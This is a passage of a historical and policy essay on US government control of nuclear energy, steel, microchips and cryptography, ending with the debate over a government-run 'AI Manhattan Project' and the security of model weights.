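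The government kept ownership of the fuel. The commission argued that this made little sense if companies could own the reactors, but the joint committee thought Congress would never let companies own enough material to make weapons. Companies could not own the fuel until Congress revised the law in 1964, according to the reference entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

Congress also worried that a few companies would dominate the industry, because contractors such as General Electric had learned about reactors at public expense while others were shut out. The 1954 act required patent owners to license their inventions to competitors for five years.

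The new reactor owners faced the risk of an accident that was very unlikely but could cause more damage than any insurer could cover, a problem the government had never had to solve for its own plants. By May 1956 insurers had formed three groups that expected to offer about $60–65 million of cover for each site. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, but several companies said the proposed cover was not enough. Willis Gale of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago electricity company, argued that the public should share the risk because it would share the benefits. An expert panel appointed by the joint committee disagreed, calling federal insurance a threat to private enterprise.

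In March 1956 two members of Congress proposed different ways to handle liability for nuclear accidents. Melvin Price wanted the government to cover damage beyond what private insurance would pay. Sterling Cole wanted to cap the companies' total liability at twice what the plant had cost to build. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined government cover with a limit on liability, so the government now bore part of the risk of privately owned reactors.

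### Did the monopoly delay nuclear power?

*How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that the choices of 1945–46 caused an important delay in civilian use. The law did keep companies out. Until 1951 most of them could not see the data they needed to judge whether a reactor was worth building. In 1947 the commission also moved power-reactor work to a laboratory near Chicago and cancelled a project at Oak Ridge, where engineers from several companies had been designing what would have been the world's first power reactor.

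A common argument is that early reactors could not have competed with coal even without the government monopoly. Thomas's plan for Monsanto depended on plutonium sales to offset the high cost of the electricity. At hearings in 1953, companies made clear that they would not pay the full cost of development. The commission therefore paid for the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, a 60-megawatt demonstration plant. The Duquesne Light Company owned only the turbines and generating equipment, and it bought steam from the government. Westinghouse designed the reactor using its experience with the Navy's submarine reactors, which the government had also paid for.

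Uranium was also scarce, and the government gave weapons priority. Even if the law had allowed private reactors in 1948, their owners would have had trouble getting fuel.

By early 1956 Consolidated Edison of New York was planning a reactor without federal financial help. It decided to do so after years of government research and a change in the law, so its plan does not show that anyone would have done the same in 1946. But the argument about cost also has a weakness, because companies that could not see the data could not look for cheaper designs. The lack of private offers before 1950 is therefore poor evidence that private engineers had nothing to contribute.

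The monopoly probably kept private industry from gaining several years of experience. There is much less reason to think it delayed competitive nuclear electricity by as long, because the government also funded the research that made the first commercial designs possible.

### A magazine works out the secret

The 1954 act kept the category of Restricted Data, with a slightly wider definition that included weapon design. Some physicists had doubted from the beginning that such secrecy could work. Soon after the war, nine of them prepared a manuscript to show that it was futile. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes their effort as an early test of the limits of free discussion.

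A much more public test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's role in nuclear secrecy, and asked it to check the facts.

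Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. In *'Born Classified'*, a column in the *New York Law Journal*, Goodale (1979) noted how unusual the government's theory was. Under this theory, the government had to show only that the article met the act's definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine had reason to believe publication would cause harm. It did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or even that an official had classified it.

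In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), decided in late March, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publication. He accepted that the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance, and he knew of no earlier injunction of this kind. But he found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build one sooner.

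The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those documents were historical and that publishing them would at most have embarrassed the government. In the magazine's case, Congress had also passed a law against disclosing the information.

He argued mainly from the harm a mistaken ruling could do. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which later courts or legislators could repair, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This reasoning accounts for how bad each mistake would be but not how likely it was. It would also let the government suppress almost anything with some small chance of contributing to a nuclear war.

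### Two physicists disagree

How much harm the article could do depended on what foreign scientists already knew. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the government a statement supporting the injunction. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought Bethe had not seen all the evidence, and the two argued about it by letter. The letters were secret or lost for more than twenty years, until Morland published them as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002).

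Kidder pointed out that a Soviet physicist had openly described one of the bomb's central principles in 1976, in connection with fusion energy research. German and Japanese scientists understood it too. Livermore's classification officer had reported this to Washington in 1977.

Bethe replied that the published clues were scattered and that only a very astute reader could put them together. France had wanted a hydrogen bomb and had excellent scientists, he wrote, yet it took ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first thermonuclear test. It actually took about eight, from 1960 to 1968, which still supports his point. Bethe worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, which he thought had scientists who could use the main idea but might not discover it themselves. He was not worried about Germany or Japan.

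Kidder had the better evidence that the principle was no longer secret, but it was reasonable for Bethe to argue that publishing a clear explanation could still help someone. Even if specialists in several countries already knew the ideas, an explanation could save a less experienced team a good deal of time.

### How the case collapsed

The injunction stopped only *The Progressive*. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that one newspaper published Hansen's letter and several more threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction,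 and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

The lawsuit had given information away. Anyone could have collected the public theories about the hydrogen bomb, but an outsider could not tell which was right. To win its case, the government had to argue that Morland's article was dangerous because much of it was correct. Warren then stated in his public findings that no correct description of the American type of design had appeared before. Kidder complained that a government statement had alarmed people by suggesting that the article came close to the real design. He thought its diagram was more likely to mislead a bomb designer.

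Officials could hardly ignore the article, since the magazine had asked them to check it and the law treated its contents as secret. But if they had ignored it, readers could not have been sure that it was more than a guess. According to Harris's summary, Wellerstein argues that from the 1970s onwards, the harder officials tried to hide bomb designs, the more attention they drew to them.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether it can forbid people from publishing a secret they have worked out themselves. Congress has kept the Restricted Data category, and Parker writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent.

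Kidder thought that the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material, and that a false belief in secrecy distracted governments from controlling it. A journalist could work out a principle from interviews and published articles, but nobody could make enriched uranium or plutonium that way.

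## Steel, microchips and cryptography, 1950–2000

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of nearly all atomic energy, but it gained much less control over other technologies it thought essential to security. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 and lost them in court within eight weeks. In the 1960s the armed forces and the space agency NASA bought almost all the first microchips, but the manufacturers stayed private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried for more than twenty years to restrict public work on cryptography. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

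### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

When the Korean War began in June 1950, most of the economic powers that Congress had given the president for the Second World War had lapsed. That September Congress passed the Defense Production Act. According to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), the act let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, requisition materials and property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labour disputes.

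Congress let four of the act's seven titles lapse in 1953, including the one on requisitioning, so a president can no longer use the act to take a factory. Of the three titles that remain, Title I covers priority orders, which let the president decide whose order a factory fills first. Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments, and install equipment in private factories. Title VII lets officials demand information from businesses, arrange voluntary agreements among companies and block foreign takeovers.

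The powers are also temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times and let them lapse twice in the past 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. The second came in October and November 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed a stopgap funding law. The draft of the law's section on expiring powers, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the act's expiry date to 11 December.

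Presidents have used the act for both missile production and deliveries of baby formula. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president can currently issue priority orders without declaring an emergency or disaster. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow these orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

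### Truman seizes the steel mills

The steelworkers' union gave notice of a strike in December 1951, but put it off while a federal board looked for a settlement. The board failed, and the union set a new date of 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's mills. He argued that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea.

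Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Truman's order let Sawyer set the workers' pay and conditions, the subject of the dispute.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of either of the two laws that allowed it to seize property. It called the procedure in the Defense Production Act, which still had its requisitioning title, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Instead, it claimed that the president had inherent power to act in an emergency.

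Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the men back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to unions, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. The union had also already delayed its strike by 100 days, longer than the law would have required.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had voted against it. Black added that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use, so the ruling protected the companies only from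 a president acting alone.

Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

### Jackson's three categories of presidential power

The six justices in the majority agreed on the result but not on the reasons. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president must have specific authority to seize private property. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence, and the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the Court's most enduring framework for judging executive power.

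Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

| What Congress has done | The president's power |
|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest, because the president has his own powers and those that Congress has given him |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" |
| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its weakest, because the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject |

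Wilson's takeover of the railways in 1917 belongs in the first row, because he acted under an Army funding law. Jackson put Truman's steel seizure in the third row, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

Jackson knew the other side's argument because he had defended the seizure of a strike-bound aircraft factory in 1941, when he was Roosevelt's attorney general. He began his opinion by recalling that service, and wrote that broad and undefined presidential powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers (Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*).

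The categories do not settle every case, because lawyers can disagree about what Congress has implied. When Congress let the requisitioning title lapse in 1953, for instance, it may have been rejecting such seizures, which would put a new one in Jackson's third category, or it may simply have thought that it no longer needed them, which would put a new one in the twilight zone. But a president might not need to argue the point, because the other seizure law in the steel case, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces, and a seizure under it would fall in the first category. That condition was not met in the steel case, because the companies were in a dispute with their own workers and had not refused any order.

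### Who bought the first microchips

Truman had tried to control an old industry by seizing it. The government influenced the new microelectronics industry mainly as a customer.

The companies made the main inventions without government money. AT&T's Bell Labs paid for the research behind the transistor, the small switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that Bell Labs was so worried the military would classify the device that it told officials about it only a week before the public announcement in 1948. The military did not classify the transistor and soon offered Bell Labs a contract to develop it further.

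The integrated circuit, or microchip, puts many transistors and other parts on one piece of semiconductor. In the 1950s the US Army, Navy and Air Force each had a programme to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on its programme, but none of the three produced the microchip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 with the company's money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that factories could mass-produce.

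Private customers were slow to buy microchips. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use microchips in its new line of computers. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Both took a considerable risk on an unproven product. Slomovic gives the figures below; the government figures for 1962–1964 are estimates.

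| Year | All US integrated circuit sales | Sales to the US government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

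The government spent nearly 29 times as much in 1968 as in 1962, but other customers' spending rose from nothing to $197 million. The government's share of spending on all semiconductors also fell. It reached 48% in 1960, then dropped to 21% in 1970 and 6% in 1973, before recovering to 12% by 1977.

### What the government got for its money

Early military orders let companies charge high prices while they learned to make chips more cheaply. The government also wanted a second company to be able to supply each part, so firms passed know-how to one another. The Navy had demanded the same of radio manufacturers in the First World War. Noyce, a Fairchild vice-president, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending. He had reason to praise his customers, but the sales figures support his view that the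 military provided the first market.

The government had little to gain from taking over the chip manufacturers. It could already buy the chips it wanted from several competing firms, which were improving them quickly. Slomovic thinks the industry would probably have arisen without the government, perhaps a few years later.

The government lost influence as its share of the chip market shrank. By the late 1970s chipmakers preferred to design for civilian customers, whose orders were larger and more predictable, and military systems were falling behind. In 1979 the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. The programme eventually cost nearly $1 billion. The department restricted commercial use of the results because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel refused to take part, and Advanced Micro Devices cited the possible security rules as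 a reason for staying out. IBM took part but combined the new technology with proprietary methods, which the department could not force it to share.

The companies that stayed out could build similar chips with their own money. By 1988 the programme's chips had gone into only one military system, new circuit cards for the F-111D aircraft, while Intel was about to release a processor with more than a million transistors. Companies that could earn more from the public than from the Pentagon no longer had to accept secrecy in order to sell their chips.

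### British scientists find public-key encryption first

At the start of the period, governments controlled cryptography much more firmly than microelectronics. They employed most of the experts, who did not publish their work. The British scientist James Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists' work gains its value from being published, but a cipher is worth most when possible enemies know least about it.

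Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected the government's own communications. In the 1960s armed forces had to distribute huge numbers of secret keys, because two people could exchange coded messages only if both already had the same key. Ellis and everyone he knew assumed this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two callers had shared no secret beforehand.

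In bed one night, Ellis worked out that the same should be possible with written messages. His proof, which he circulated inside the agency in January 1970, used three enormous tables that anyone could own:

1. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and openly sends the sender the result.
2. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message, then sends it back.
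3. The recipient uses the secret number and the third table to recover the message.

If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has seen everything except the secret number cannot work backwards to it. Nobody could build such tables, so the agency needed a mathematical operation that did the same job.

Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, the published number is 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 15 and divides by 15, and the remainder is the coded message:

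2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves 8 when divided by 15

The recipient knows the two primes and can use them to find a decoding power. It is the number that, multiplied by 15, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8. That number is 7, because 15 × 7 = 105, which is one more than 13 × 8. The recipient then recovers the message:

8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 2 when divided by 15

It is easy to factor 15 into the primes 3 and 5. When two primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but finding them from their product is extremely hard.

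A couple of months later, Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson brought him another method. Williamson later devised a simpler one, in which two people each send a number openly and end up sharing a third number that nobody else can calculate.

### The same ideas appear in public

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers in California, published the general idea and a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's second one. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method that became known as RSA, after their initials. Ellis considered Cocks's method a special case of RSA.

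Schneier (1998) reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the Americans did not know about the British work, and that GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few days after Ellis had died. Diffie accepted the British claim to have made the invention in parallel, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. Although the secrecy held, it kept Cocks's method out of public hands for less than three and a half years. Williamson did not write up his simpler method until August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs.

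In 1977 Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle presented a public-key system based on a different mathematical problem. The system later proved weak, but Ellis admitted that the closed community had not anticipated it.

### A secrecy order on a university professor

The American government's first attempt to restrain the new research came from an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms export rules by publishing work on cryptography or presenting it to foreigners, because the government classed encryption as a munition. Before a conference at Cornell University that October, Stanford's lawyers advised that the university could defend Hellman, a professor, more easily than his students. Hellman therefore presented the students' papers himself, and nobody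 prosecuted him.

In April 1978 the government used one of the secrecy orders described earlier against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The order forbade him to discuss the device. His research was unclassified and had a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The university's chancellor protested publicly, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic mistake.

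At about the same time, four inventors in Seattle received an order covering a cheap device for scrambling telephone and radio conversations. They had no university supporting them. The government withdrew their order too, but not until October.

The export rules were also legally weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic research would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The rules remained in force, but officials risked having them struck down if they took a researcher to court.

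### Asking researchers to send their papers

Inman decided to negotiate. In 1979 he gave an unusual public speech, arguing that open research on cryptography could harm the country's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

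Some researchers did send papers, and the agency objected to few of them. The arrangement resembled the physicists' Reference Committee of 1940, but the physicists had feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and most cryptographers had no such fear. Many thought that publishing ciphers made them safer, because other experts could look for flaws. Secrecy in 1940 had also depended on a few journals, whereas by the late 1980s anyone with a network connection could publish.

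In 1989, a request from the NSA was not enough to keep a paper by Merkle from the public. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed new ciphers, and the company asked the government about exporting them. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

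### Forty bits for foreigners

Export licences gave the government far more power over companies than over professors. Software firms wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad, but they needed permission to export it. In 1992 officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that a codebreaker may have to try:

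- 40 bits: about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits, the length in the US government's own standard: 65,536 times as many
- 128 bits: more than 300 million billion billion times as many as 40 bits

The internet company Netscape issued a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a message from the foreign version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that machine's speed, testing every possible 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds.

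The export rules were easier to enforce against a large company than against a free program. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt email with public keys, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

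### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public stronger telephone encryption through the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. The government would hold the keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each store half of it. At the start of a call, the phone would send the temporary key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the two halves, decrypt the temporary key and listen.

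The scheme was voluntary. Officials hoped that government orders would make the chip cheap enough to become the standard, as military orders had done for integrated circuits. But the government had been the only customer for integrated circuits in 1962, whereas in 1993 it bought a small share of the world's telephones. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use other encryption.

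Users could also defeat the chip's wiretap feature. To prevent this, the receiving chip checked the extra block of data and would not work without a valid one. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or some 42 minutes, on average. The call would then be secure, and police could not unlock it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to plans for private companies to store the keys, but these also failed to attract customers.

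### Is computer code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials answered that he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help.

He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A rule requiring a licence to publish it was therefore, he said, a prior restraint, the type of censorship that American courts are most reluctant to allow. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did. A person who loaded it into a computer had a working encryption device, whatever its author had meant to express.

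Both descriptions are accurate, and judges disagreed about which mattered more. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in 1996. The administration then moved most encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, and she ruled against the new rules too. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one, emphasising that officials had almost unlimited power to refuse licences and that applicants had no proper way to appeal to a court. But in a similar case in 1996, a judge in Washington had sided with the government, which had let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

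Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The government changed its rules before they could decide. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

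The courts were less deferential to the government than Judge Warren had been in the *Progressive* case, which involved a single article on the hydrogen bomb. In Bernstein's case the government was defending a licensing system for a whole field, and foreigners had already published much of the work in it.

### The rules of January 2000

By then the government had lost much of its support among experts and in Congress. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, several of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended gradually loosening the export controls. Many members of the House of Representatives backed a bill to remove most of those controls.

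The White House announced a change in encryption export policy in September 1999, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a one-time review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in all but a few embargoed countries. Anyone could post freely available encryption source code on the internet after notifying the government.

Several pressures contributed to the retreat, but they affected different controls. GCHQ's secrecy failed because Americans independently discovered what it had kept secret. No law could have prevented this, since they needed only mathematics. Independent discovery does not explain why the export rules failed, because those rules restricted products whose designs were already public.

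Encryption products made abroad did more to undermine the export rules. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries. American companies that could not sell 128-bit software abroad lost orders to foreign companies that could. In October 2000, the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its next encryption standard.

Commercial demand probably mattered most. In 1978 few businesses needed encryption, and those who objected to controls were mainly academics. By 1999 companies wanted to sell goods and run bank accounts over the internet, and weak encryption exposed their customers to thieves. The software industry could tell Congress that the rules were costing it sales and making Americans less safe. The courts added pressure because the government had a real chance of losing Bernstein's case for good, but no final ruling forced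 it to act.

The NSA's export rules gained it time by keeping strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s. Some products sold in the United States were also affected, because companies did not want to maintain two versions. During those years the agency could read messages that better software would have protected. The rules could not have given officials a lasting monopoly, because encryption does not require a scarce material, such as enriched uranium, that they could control.

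## The case for and against expecting an AI Manhattan Project

The US government could not keep control of encryption, which needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so some people expect governments to control it more like the atomic bomb. Since 2024, a widely read forecast and a commission that advises Congress have used the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Critics reply that the bomb was an exception among military technologies, and that a national AI project would provoke China.

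### What people mean by the name

An "AI Manhattan Project" can mean a public spending programme, a merger of AI companies or a secret weapons project. The United States already has the spending programme. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and that November President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, leads the mission.

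Genesis is mostly about science. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), the mission will train scientific models on government datasets and create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. Several agencies were contributing to it (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*), and it had 297 projects by October 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Its head, Darío Gil, has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Genesis builds on data and laboratories that the government already owned, so it does not absorb anything.

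Barnett and Scher think a successful national project would probably absorb friendly AI developers and block hostile ones. They suggest the government could do this by nationalising companies, starting its own project or partnering with industry. No such merger of developers had happened by late 2026.

A secret AI weapons project would also move researchers and chips to guarded sites and hide the results. It would have to merge competing companies while keeping the work secret. The original Manhattan Project was also secret, but it had no competing companies to merge because no atomic industry existed in 1942.

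In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme as a model, which was public and run by civilians. They fear that secrecy would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, much as nuclear power's association with weapons made people distrust it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a government project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He did not think the government had to own the companies, and wrote that the project might be a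 joint venture or resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

His argument starts from a forecast that AI would beat people with doctorates at problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 and begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. He also expected a demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to alarm Washington. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The timetable has held up well so far. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. Officials intervened in the release of particular models that year, but the leading developers are still separate companies in private hands.

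The forecast therefore depends on what governments do once they are alarmed. Aschenbrenner compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress went from complacency to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The pandemic response is good evidence that Congress can find money quickly, but it does little to support the prediction of a takeover, because the government got vaccines through priority orders and contracts and left the manufacturers in private hands.

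He also writes that the Manhattan Project began once most scientists believed a bomb could be built, but Bush and Conant persuaded Roosevelt with the help of a British report that most American physicists had not seen. A few well-placed advisers might be enough to start an AI project too, which makes its timing harder to predict from the opinions of scientists in general.

### Would a government keep the weights safe?

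Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is reason enough for a government project. He argues that a private company cannot protect its model weights and training methods from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Protecting them, he says, would take strict vetting, constant monitoring, restrictions on leaving the project and physical defence of the data centres. He thought the discovery of Chinese spying inside the companies was a likely trigger for such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) later asserted that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but no government takeover followed.

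The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and compartmentalisation, but Fuchs and Hall still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Toby Ord, who studied the bomb's development, expects, based on this precedent, that important AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

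A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model, whereas Soviet engineers with stolen documents still had to find uranium and build reactors. This difference strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument. Government guards might also protect a file better than they protected knowledge that scientists carried in their heads. A RAND report found that without government help, companies might be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. But these points support helping companies with security, which the government could do by contract without running them.

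### The race with China

The last premise is that the United States must build advanced AI first. Aschenbrenner thought China had probably noticed the stakes and would start a formidable programme of its own. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that fear of a rival can start a project, whether or not the rival is ahead. Roosevelt's advisers committed to an all-out effort with hardly any information about the German one.

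The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) relied on the same fear. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for a warning from intelligence agencies. This is a reason to prepare, but it would apply equally if China were far behind.

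The commission's proposals were less dramatic than the name suggested. It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest level of priority order. Kuiken said that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had done. He was right about the contracts, but the Army also owned the bomb plants, kept them secret from almost everyone and paid for nearly all of the work, and the commission proposed none of these measures for AI.

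By late 2026, the nearest thing to the commission's project was Genesis, which the president began by executive order. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. He also thought Congress would have to take part because of the cost. Nobody could hide trillions of dollars in spending the way Groves hid the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress.

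### How much computing power a project could add

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what a national AI project could do if money and political support were plentiful. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They put these shares at 0.4% and 0.8% respectively, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year at 2025 prices. Chessen and Martell give 0.4% for both programmes.

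Berg and Ho measured the result in the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Their calculation takes the Apollo figure and these assumptions:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Spending | $244 billion a year for three years |
| Share that buys hardware | 80% |
| Chip speed per dollar | 22 billion operations a second, rising 30% a year |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
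| Share of the chips' top speed achieved | 40% |
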